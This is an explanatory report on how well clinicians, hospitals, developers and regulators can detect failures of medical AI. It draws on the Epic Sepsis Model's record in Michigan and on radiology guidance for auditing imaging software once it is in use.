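# Clinicians as monitors of medical AI: who is responsible for catching failures, and whether clinicians can

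## Which failures of medical AI can be seen, and by whom

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns in past data to estimate a patient's risk, interpret a scan or write clinical text. It makes mistakes, and it can become less accurate after a hospital installs it. Hospitals, regulators and developers rely on clinicians (the doctors, nurses and other professionals who treat patients and use the software's output) to notice both problems. How much they can notice depends on the kind of system, the kind of failure and the number of patients they see.

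Clinicians now meet these systems often. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question about their own practice, 72% used AI for at least one task, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, combines the two groups to report that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", which somewhat overstates use. The unsure 9% also matter because a doctor who does not know which tools are running cannot report that one of them has failed.

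The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. Some 28% used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to assist diagnosis. As for training in AI, 27% had received none from any source, and only 11% of those with some training had received "a lot".

### Risk scores, image readers and language models

Risk-scoring programs run inside the electronic patient record. They use vital signs, laboratory results and other entries to calculate how likely a patient is to have a condition or soon develop it, and they alert staff when the score passes a threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the company behind one of the main US record systems, does this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

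Whether a regulator has examined a score depends on fine distinctions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight. The CITI Program, a training provider, also counts sepsis alerts as devices. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes risk scores in emergency departments as often locally developed and unregulated.

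The position is clearer for image-reading software, because the FDA treats it as a device. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that analyses a CT scan of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor then looks at the same scan and decides. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Imaging tools made up nearly 80% of a slightly earlier list, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). Most AI-enabled devices came to market by a route that requires the developer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

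Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text. A doctor might use one to draft a reply to a patient's message or to suggest possible diagnoses for a case the doctor describes. These models are a type of generative AI, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the models primary care doctors use are often general-purpose products outside device regulation.

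A clinician's chance of catching an AI's mistake depends partly on what they can compare the output with. A radiologist can check it against the scan, and a doctor reviewing a drafted reply can check it against the patient's record if there is time to open it. A nurse who receives a sepsis probability of 7% can compare it only with an impression of how ill the patient looks.

### Output errors, performance decline and omissions

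An output error is a wrong result for one patient, such as a bleed that the software did not mark. These errors occur even when the system works as its developer promised. Software with a sensitivity of 97%, for example, misses three of every 100 patients who have the condition.

Performance decline is a fall in accuracy across many patients, and no single output need look odd. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, incoming data and hospital infrastructure as possible causes. A common cause is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a system and the data it now receives, which led a Michigan hospital to switch off a sepsis alert. Testing before release gives little warning because the usual methods, retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks, are in the FDA's words "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic,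 real-world environments".

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems through routine use in one large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their alert thresholds during the study, yet none performed as stably as its validation had suggested. Calibration often declined first. A score is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the condition. A score can lose calibration and still rank patients correctly by risk, but the alert threshold then no longer corresponds to the level of risk the hospital intended. Kopanitsa calls the decline silent because the systems keep producing predictions as their performance worsens. All four systems belonged to one organisation, so the study is better evidence that silent decline happens than of how often it happens.

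Failures also differ in whether they show the clinician something wrong or leave something out. A clinician who sees a false alarm can examine the patient and disagree with it. When the system misses a patient, it displays nothing for the clinician to question. An omission in a language model's answer can be hard to notice because the rest of the text reads well.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. The test used 100 cases from real requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm, and the researchers used these ratings to score the systems' advice. Depending on the system, the advice contained an error with potential for severe harm in up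 to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers consider omissions especially dangerous because "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". Their scoring probably inflates the share of omissions somewhat, because the automatic grader often marked advice as missing when a model had implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well supply unprompted.

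Hospital notes show a similar pattern. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Records written by the language models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek averaged 1.45 and 1.62 omissions, compared with 0.68 in records written by physicians. Invented facts were about equally common in all three groups, at roughly one for every four records. Omissions were therefore about six times as common as inventions in the models' records, so a reviewer who checks such a draft mainly for inventions is looking for the rarer problem.

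### What each party can observe

Besides the clinician, three other parties could notice a failure: the hospital that buys or builds the system and deploys it, the developer, and the regulator. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight similarly, into correcting single outputs in real time, monitoring the system's behaviour in aggregate, and enforcing rules and contracts.

A clinician sees one patient at a time, and sees that patient better than anyone else does. A nurse at the bedside, for example, may know that a loose sensor caused an alarming heart rate reading. But clinicians usually can't see everyone else's patients, and often don't learn what happened to their own after discharge, so trends are hard for them to notice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 participants, 38%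 of them final-year medical students, an AI that classified heart sounds, and let its accuracy fall from 90% to zero over 40 recordings. Afterwards, six participants reported noticing a decline, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The decline might well be subtler in a clinic.

Hospital staff can monitor the system across all the patients at one site. They can compare its outputs with later diagnoses and watch for signals that require no diagnosis. In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing inputs and late-arriving data gave early indications of trouble. For the head-scan program, Gaube and colleagues assign this monitoring to a senior radiologist who audits decisions and to clinical safety officers who watch for drift. However, staff cannot tell from one hospital's figures whether a problem is local or affects every customer.

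The developer could in principle make that comparison. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns drift tracking to developers and leaves hospitals to check that a system is safe in the clinical workflow, but notes that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations. A developer may know how often its software raises an alert at each of fifty hospitals but never learn which patients were ill.

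The regulator relies largely on the developer's evidence before release and on reports of malfunction or harm afterwards. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a UK paper, judges such reports an insufficient safeguard on their own because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low. Systematic measurement is also rare. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools on the FDA's register had a plan for surveillance after release. Because the FDA has authority over AI tools only if they are medical devices, it may never learn of a general-purpose chatbot's failure in a clinic. Reports from the ward also depend on someone there noticing a problem, so they leave out failures that clinicians cannot see.

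### A decline in one clinician's caseload

A clinician who sees few patients with a condition has almost no way of telling when an AI system starts to miss more of them. Suppose a clinician sees 200 patients a month and 2% of them, four people, have a condition that the system should flag. At a sensitivity of 80%, the system misses an average of 0.8 of the four each month. If sensitivity drops to 60%, it misses 1.6. At 80% sensitivity, two or more misses occur by chance in 18% of months. At 60%, they occur in 52% of months, so nearly half of months still have one miss or none, as most months did before the decline.

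Among the 20,000 patients of 100 such clinicians, 400 have the condition, and expected misses rise from 80 to 160. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far chance moves a count from its average, is √(400 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 8, so the increase of 80 is ten standard deviations, far more than chance would produce. For a single clinician, the standard deviation is √(4 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8, and the increase of 0.8 is only one standard deviation. Ten clinicians who pooled their figures would pass three standard deviations within a month, while one clinician would need nine months to reach three, even with a perfect count.

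All this assumes that somebody establishes who had the condition, which is the laborious part. The 160 missed patients are among the thousands whom the system did not flag, and they are found only through a later test, a return visit or an audit. A hospital that followed up only the flagged patients would see confirmed cases fall from 320 to 240, but that could equally mean that fewer people were ill. Diagnoses also arrive late, and in Kopanitsa's study slow documentation hindered the monitoring that relied on them. Using the system can also distort the diagnoses. If an alert prompts early treatment and the patient never develops the full condition, the alert may be recorded as false even though it was correct.

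Some methods reduce the labour of monitoring. Dolin and colleagues argue for separate formal statistical tests to detect changes in the incoming data and falls in performance, with designs that need few confirmed diagnoses. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software reports as normal without a radiologist.

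### Errors that get past clinician review

Clinician review, also commonly called "human in the loop", is the step in which a clinician accepts, changes or rejects an AI output before it affects a patient. In radiology, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, it most often means that a radiologist reviews and edits the software's output before it enters the official record. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider such review a flawed safeguard, though they note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it.

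In one example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overruling it means writing extra documentation, reassuring the patient, and facing legal exposure if the tool turns out to be right. To catch an error, the clinician must both notice it and be willing to act against the software.

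Automation bias weakens review at both points. It is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what the system did not flag. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists this over-reliance among the unintended consequences of deploying AI, along with alert fatigue and misplaced confidence in fluent but inaccurate text. Experimenters have measured automation bias by giving radiologists wrong AI readings.

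The share of output errors that review finds and corrects is its catch rate. The number of errors that reach patients is then:

outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In another illustrative example, 5% of 1,000 AI-drafted messages are wrong and clinicians catch 60% of those, so 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 20 errors get through. If the developer then halves the error rate to 2.5%, but clinicians, who now seldom find errors, catch only 20% of them, 1,000 × 0.025 × 0.8 = 20 still get through. Fewer errors reach patients only if the catch rate stays above 20%. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make clinicians more likely to accept the remaining errors. Whether catch rates fall that far as systems improve is an empirical question.

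The clinicians' experience would be misleading in this example. They correct 30 wrong drafts with the older model and five with the newer one. Errors would seem to have fallen by five-sixths, both to them and to a hospital that judged the system by counting corrections, but patients would still receive 20 wrong messages in every thousand.

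## The sepsis alert switched off in Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital stopped sending its staff alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model. It had admitted its first Covid-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses had since reported that the model was alerting too often. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues use the episode as their main example of dataset shift in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They write that clinicians are "generally responsible for identifying and reporting emerging problems" with AI, and ask whether clinicians are prepared to do so.

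The nurses in Michigan identified a problem, but the model had a more serious weakness that predated the pandemic. Researchers needed the records of 38,455 hospital stays to measure that weakness.

### What the nurses noticed

The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculated it every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on data from three healthcare organisations, none of them Michigan. A hospital committee chose to alert staff at scores of six or more, within Epic's suggested range of five to eight.

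According to Finlayson and colleagues, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model began raising spurious alerts. The hospital's AI governance committee, which one of the letter's authors chaired, then took the model out of use.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression against the model's output in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before their first Covid-19 cases, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so 9% of patients triggered one. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, or 21%. Alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by a third.

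Cancelled operations explain only part of the rise in the percentage, because they left fewer relatively healthy patients in hospital. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised it to only 14% (953 of 6,634). The rest of the increase came from extra alerts, perhaps because the patients in hospital were sicker than before.

So the nurses were right about the volume of alerts. It is harder to say whether the model had also become less accurate, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the model separated patients with and without sepsis about as well among Covid-19 patients as among others. That is compatible with a sharp rise in alerts, because nearly everyone's score can go up without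 changing how patients rank against each other.

The letter's word "spurious" is therefore somewhat stronger than the published figures support. The hospital still had a good reason to pause the alerts, since many procedures that follow a sepsis alert are meant for bacterial infections and may not suit a patient with Covid-19.

### Who should look for which change

Finlayson and colleagues call Michigan an extreme example and warn that many causes of dataset shift are more subtle. Their letter lists 14 changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. For each, they give one task to the hospital's governance committee and another to frontline clinicians. A condensed version of the checklist follows.

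| Change | Governance committee | Frontline clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: new scanners, tests or other devices | Compare devices with those the model expects; track replacements | Report changes in how staff collect data |
| Technology: new codes or terms for storing data | Have the IT department flag hospital-wide changes | Report changes that IT may miss, such as new note templates |
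| Technology: new or updated record system | Check data definitions before the switch; watch inputs and outputs after it | Report data errors and models that behave differently |
| Population: new patient groups | Track patients' characteristics and accuracy by group | Report patients unlike those the service usually sees |
| Setting: new type of clinic or ward | Run the model silently first | Report outputs that make less sense in the new setting |
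| Population: new treatments | Monitor accuracy and calibration | Report systematic over- or underprediction |
| Population: more or less of a disease | Monitor diagnoses, accuracy and calibration | Report over- or underprediction in particular groups |
| Population: seasons | Look for seasonal patterns in performance | Report over- or underprediction in particular seasons |
| Population: new disease or other shock | Monitor performance; keep channels open for reports | Report models that the event may affect |
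| Behaviour: new payment incentives | Monitor accuracy; ask about coming changes in coding | Report models that depend on diagnostic codes |
| Behaviour: patients act differently | Review the model's assumptions about behaviour | Report trends seen in the clinic or the literature |
| Behaviour: clinical practice changes | Coordinate with departments; monitor automatically | Report subtle changes in practice |
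| Behaviour: new disease definitions | Recheck performance | Report models that need reassessment |
| Behaviour: staff adapt to the AI itself | Train staff; monitor over- and underreliance | Know the intended use; watch for their own biases |

The examples in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* let us check how much of the right-hand column a doctor on a ward could do.

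Some changes are obvious to anyone treating patients. For example, hospitals adopted high-sensitivity tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A positive result on the older tests almost always meant a heart attack, but the newer tests can be positive in various conditions. Doctors had to relearn how to read the result, so they would have noticed the change. They would also know about a pandemic, a new treatment or a merger that brought in patients from a rural area.

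But a doctor can know about a change without knowing that it affects a model. In one analysis that the supplement cites, the time a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more useful for prediction than the result for up to 86% of tests. If a ward adds a test to the standard orders for every new patient, risk scores might go up although nobody is sicker. The ward's doctors would know about the new test, but they would have no reason to connect it with the score unless someone had told them which data the score uses.

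Other changes are invisible from the bedside. A program that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital changed its data-management software, because the new system recorded the same measurements slightly differently. A doctor would have seen the same blood pressure on the screen as before. Another program, for detecting hip fractures, had learned to depend on the model of X-ray scanner and even the date of the order. Radiographers would know about a new scanner, but not that the program relied on the old one.

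In three rows, clinicians are asked to report systematic over- or underprediction. The supplement's example is a cardiovascular risk score that became miscalibrated over time, most plausibly because more people were taking statins. No doctor could detect that miscalibration from one caseload. The last row is difficult in a different way, because people who rely too much on a system have trouble noticing that they do.

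A ward doctor could find out that something had changed in most of the 14 rows, but could tell whether the model had become worse in very few of them. The arrangement works best when clinicians report events and the committee measures their effect. Finlayson and colleagues give similar general advice, that staff should flag concerns and the committee should carry out the formal review. They add that reporting must be easy and that the committee should tell whoever reported a concern what came of it.

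### A weakness that predated the pandemic

All 14 rows describe a model that worked and then stopped working, but the Epic Sepsis Model had performed poorly in Michigan before anything changed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 adults admitted to the hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

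To measure how well the score ranked patients, the researchers used a standard statistic, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 in Michigan.

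At the alert threshold of six, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843. The model therefore flagged 38 stays for each patient whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the original model and found an AUROC of 0.65. One of the three covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict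 depends on hospital factors*. A good warning would be especially useful in those hospitals.

### Why users had not exposed it

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by then, so thousands of clinicians had seen its alerts, but the missed cases produced no alert for them to see. When a doctor recognised sepsis unaided in one of the 1,709 missed patients, the doctor treated it, and nothing prompted anyone to check whether the score had stayed low. When nobody recognised it promptly, the delay looked like human error in a notoriously difficult diagnosis.

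Clinicians could see the false alarms, but these seldom looked like a malfunction. Karandeep Singh, who worked on both the letter and the validation, said in the University of Michigan's article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that while sepsis is unfolding "it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not". A nurse who finds nothing alarming in a flagged patient can't be certain that the alert was wrong, because it may have been early. And if, from the first week onwards, seven of every eight flagged patients turn out not to have sepsis, then false alarms are the system's normal output.

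People who receive many such alerts respond to fewer of them, including the correct ones. This alert fatigue affects reporting as well as treatment. Dismissing an alert takes a moment, but filing a report takes minutes, and a nurse who filed one for every false alarm would have little time left for patients. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that, across the country, the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

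Staff could compare the spring 2020 surge with the month before, but they had nothing to compare the model's ordinary performance with, because they had never worked with a better version.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 validation. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. According to Epic, that setting would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher threshold with fewer false positives. Epic also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

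The point about the threshold is weak, because Michigan used a threshold of six, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. Changing the threshold would not have changed the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds.

The 183 patients are a better argument for the alert, because delayed treatment of sepsis kills people and a hospital might accept a good deal of wasted effort to find such patients. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose clinicians had access to the warnings got antibiotics sooner and averaged more days alive and out of hospital. The warnings there went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so someone was ready to act on them. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in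 the time to antibiotics. An alert's benefit appears to depend on what the hospital does with it, and a poor predictor may still speed up a treatment that a clinician was already considering.

### How a score can borrow from treatment

Singh attributed part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to how Epic defined the start of sepsis when it developed the model. Epic defined it as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Together, these choices can make a score look better than it is.

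Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and at 10:15 the patient's score rises above six. At noon the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the score with the criteria will credit the model with a warning almost two hours ahead, although the doctor acted before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because the data the model uses to make its prediction already contains information about the answer.

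Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays between 2018 and 2020. In 85% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
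|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Not all of that fall comes from leakage, because predicting earlier is harder and the record contains less information at that stage. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell more, by 0.15, which suggests that the model had relied on clinicians' suspicions, but much of that drop probably reflects the harder task.

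Epic replied to this study too. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the model in different clinical workflows and published on its positive effect on patients.

Leakage also undermines one of the main signals that Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to look for, a mismatch between the model's predictions and their own judgement. When a doctor has just ordered antibiotics and then sees a sepsis alert, the prediction matches the doctor's judgement. This is reassuring, but the match occurs because the model used the doctor's order as an input.

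### The revised model

These results describe the first version of Epic's model. Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, before the Michigan validation appeared, and released it in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now adjust the model using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

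Michigan went back to the first version at some point after the pause. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of the second version, covered four health systems, including Michigan, that had all used the original for live alerts until they switched. The study followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits after the switch, while the old model ran silently on the same patients.

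The new version performed clearly better, with an AUROC ranging from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order that suggested a clinician suspected sepsis, the range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the model no longer seems to depend much on clinicians' suspicions. This stricter test matters because clinicians may suspect sepsis hours before its formal onset. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and said they would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time.

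Most alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% (in Michigan) and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. In Michigan the researchers also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the model cannot reliably score patients who meet the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count is available.

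The results look worse to someone receiving the alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently in three hospitals near Boston, without adjusting it to local patients. Judged in the usual way, by each patient's highest score, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and produced six false alerts for every true one. When they tested hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found higher hour-by-hour AUROCs, between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four or 12 hours, in hospitals that had all tuned the model first.

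The two groups' findings also have different implications for how to reduce alert fatigue. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient, and found that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce their number. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They explain that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and the silence that follows can cover the hours when a correct alert would have appeared. A hospital that silences repeat alerts to spare its nurses may therefore create new misses that the nurses cannot see.

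Even the validation studies leave out some of the model's misses. Under the Sepsis-3 definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If neither the model nor the staff recognised a patient's sepsis, and nobody treated it, that patient appears in the data as not having had sepsis.

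## What hospitals check once a system is in use

In Michigan, nurses complained about the sepsis alert and a governance committee switched it off. Such committees are now common in US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force specifically for it in 2024. Predictive AI here means risk scores and similar programs, not language models. A committee can act only on what somebody measures or reports, and hospitals vary widely in how much they measure.

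### Committees and the clinicians on them

Hospitals in the survey could name more than one party as accountable for evaluating their models, and 74% did. Besides the dedicated committee, 60% named division or department heads, 56% a more general committee for clinical decision support, 55% a senior executive such as the chief information officer, and 41% IT staff. Chang and colleagues compare this to finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence. The comparison gives hospitals too much credit, because they only ticked boxes on a form, and two bodies that share responsibility for a model can each assume that the other is checking it.

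Some of these people are clinicians, since doctors often head hospital departments. But the questionnaire did not cover who sits on the committees, whether practising doctors and nurses have a vote, or who may suspend a system. The power to suspend matters because a nurse can dismiss an alert for one patient, but only someone with authority over the whole system can stop the alerts for everyone.

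*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and governance problems, recommends a multidisciplinary committee that starts work before the hospital buys an AI system. The committee would decide which uses are acceptable and name an accountable owner for each system. For high-risk uses, the hospital would test the system on its own patients, rehearse the workflow and write a rollback plan for how staff would go back to working without it. Frontline staff would need an easy way to report problems.

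Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), who work at or with Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, argue in *From principles to practice* that a hospital should write down, for each AI system, what fall in performance it considers unacceptable, what happens when it finds one, who may act on an alert and who may override it. Such details can matter a lot, as in their example of a Chi Mei program that warns when a dialysis patient's blood pressure is likely to drop within the hour. The program alerts staff at a model score of 0.355, but the dashboard rescales the scores so that clinicians see 0.50 at that point. A nurse who took 0.50 to mean an even chance might report that the program was overpredicting when it was working as designed.

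The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance on responsible use of AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In June 2026 it launched a certification based on five areas, which HIT Consultant (2026) lists as governance; data management; reduction of risk and bias; monitoring and validation of safety performance; and transparency, education and training. The certification therefore covers monitoring once a system is in use, but it is voluntary, so hospitals that do no monitoring can choose not to apply.

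### How a radiology department should monitor its software

The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for UK radiologists and clinical oncologists, gives much more specific advice in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). The guidance covers software that helps interpret medical images, once a department starts using it. Under the guidance, one named person is responsible for the monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. Medical physicists, engineers and IT staff help, and a local protocol sets out who does what.

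The department begins with an inventory of its AI products, listing each one's developer, current software version and year of installation. UK radiation rules have required such a list since October 2024 for software that helps read X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The Royal College suggests adding other AI devices.

Staff then monitor whether people use the software as intended, whether it processes all the relevant scans promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. To judge accuracy, they regularly compare its findings with pathology results or the patient's final diagnosis where they can, and otherwise with the radiologist's report or later scans. They also track how often the software and the radiologists disagree, whether results differ between scanners, and whether the mix of patients is changing. The developer should supply figures on processing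 times and failures, and may provide a dashboard. Between full audits, the department can watch easily measured indicators such as the share of scans that the software flags.

The Royal College describes an example audit of software that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The software first runs in "shadow mode", with its results hidden from clinicians. Auditors count the cases that the software flagged and the original report missed, and divide by the number of confirmed cases. If there were 50 confirmed cases and the software flagged four that radiologists had missed, this enhanced detection rate would be 8%. The department can use the rate to judge what it might gain from switching the software on. Auditors can then repeat the audit during live use, in a simple or a fuller form.

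In the simple form, staff collect every X-ray that the software flagged and check whether each flag was correct. This measures false alarms but cannot find missed cases. The fuller form starts with a text search for every report that mentions a pneumothorax. Staff compare these reports with the software's findings, and an expert radiologist ideally settles any disagreement. This finds cases that the software missed but the original radiologist reported.

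However, if the software and the radiologist both miss a pneumothorax, the audit counts it as a correct negative because the software and the report agree. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax, and the software correctly flags 80 of them. If radiologists report those 80 and 15 of the other 20, the audit finds 95 cases and puts the software's sensitivity at 84% (80 of 95). If the radiologists come to rely on the software and report only five of the other 20, the audit finds 85 cases, and sensitivity appears to rise to 94%, even though the software has not changed and ten more patients have gone undiagnosed. Pathology results or final diagnoses, which the Royal College prefers as a standard, would avoid much of this problem, but they take longer to arrive and many patients never have them.

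### How often to audit, and when to suspend

The Royal College leaves local governance meetings to decide how often to audit, how many cases to sample and which thresholds should trigger escalation, based on the clinical risk and the workload. Its only numerical trigger is an example in which the rate of disagreement between software and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audit cycles. The department could then review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. The Royal College also lists temporarily suspending the software as a possible response to more disagreement or lower sensitivity, but gives no threshold for doing so.

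A rise in disagreements from 3% to 8% is stronger evidence of a change when the department audits more cases. With 100 cases per cycle, disagreements go from three to eight. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 3.2 from chance alone, so an increase of five is weak evidence. With 400 cases per cycle, disagreements go from 12 to 32, an increase of just over three standard deviations for counts of that size, which is hard to attribute to chance. The smaller audit could justify a closer look, which takes little work, but not withdrawing software that might be helping patients. The Royal College suggests that where text-search tools are lacking, targeted manual review can provide "equivalent assurance on a smaller scale". That seems optimistic, because a small sample can detect only a large change.

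It makes sense for each department to set its own thresholds, because software that looks for a collapsed lung in an emergency needs closer attention than a program with little effect on treatment, and hospitals differ in how many patients they see. But two hospitals with the same software and the same fall in accuracy could reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule. The problem also exists outside radiology. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* covered 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring after launch, but that thresholds for action and corrective responses were weakly standardised.

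An update is an obvious time for an extra check. In one of the Royal College's two examples, a routine upgrade to the mammography software at one site tripled the rate at which a breast-screening AI recommended recalling women for further tests. It was soon flagging nearly half of all scans. The clinical team noticed, as the nurses in Michigan had, and a new threshold brought the rate back to normal.

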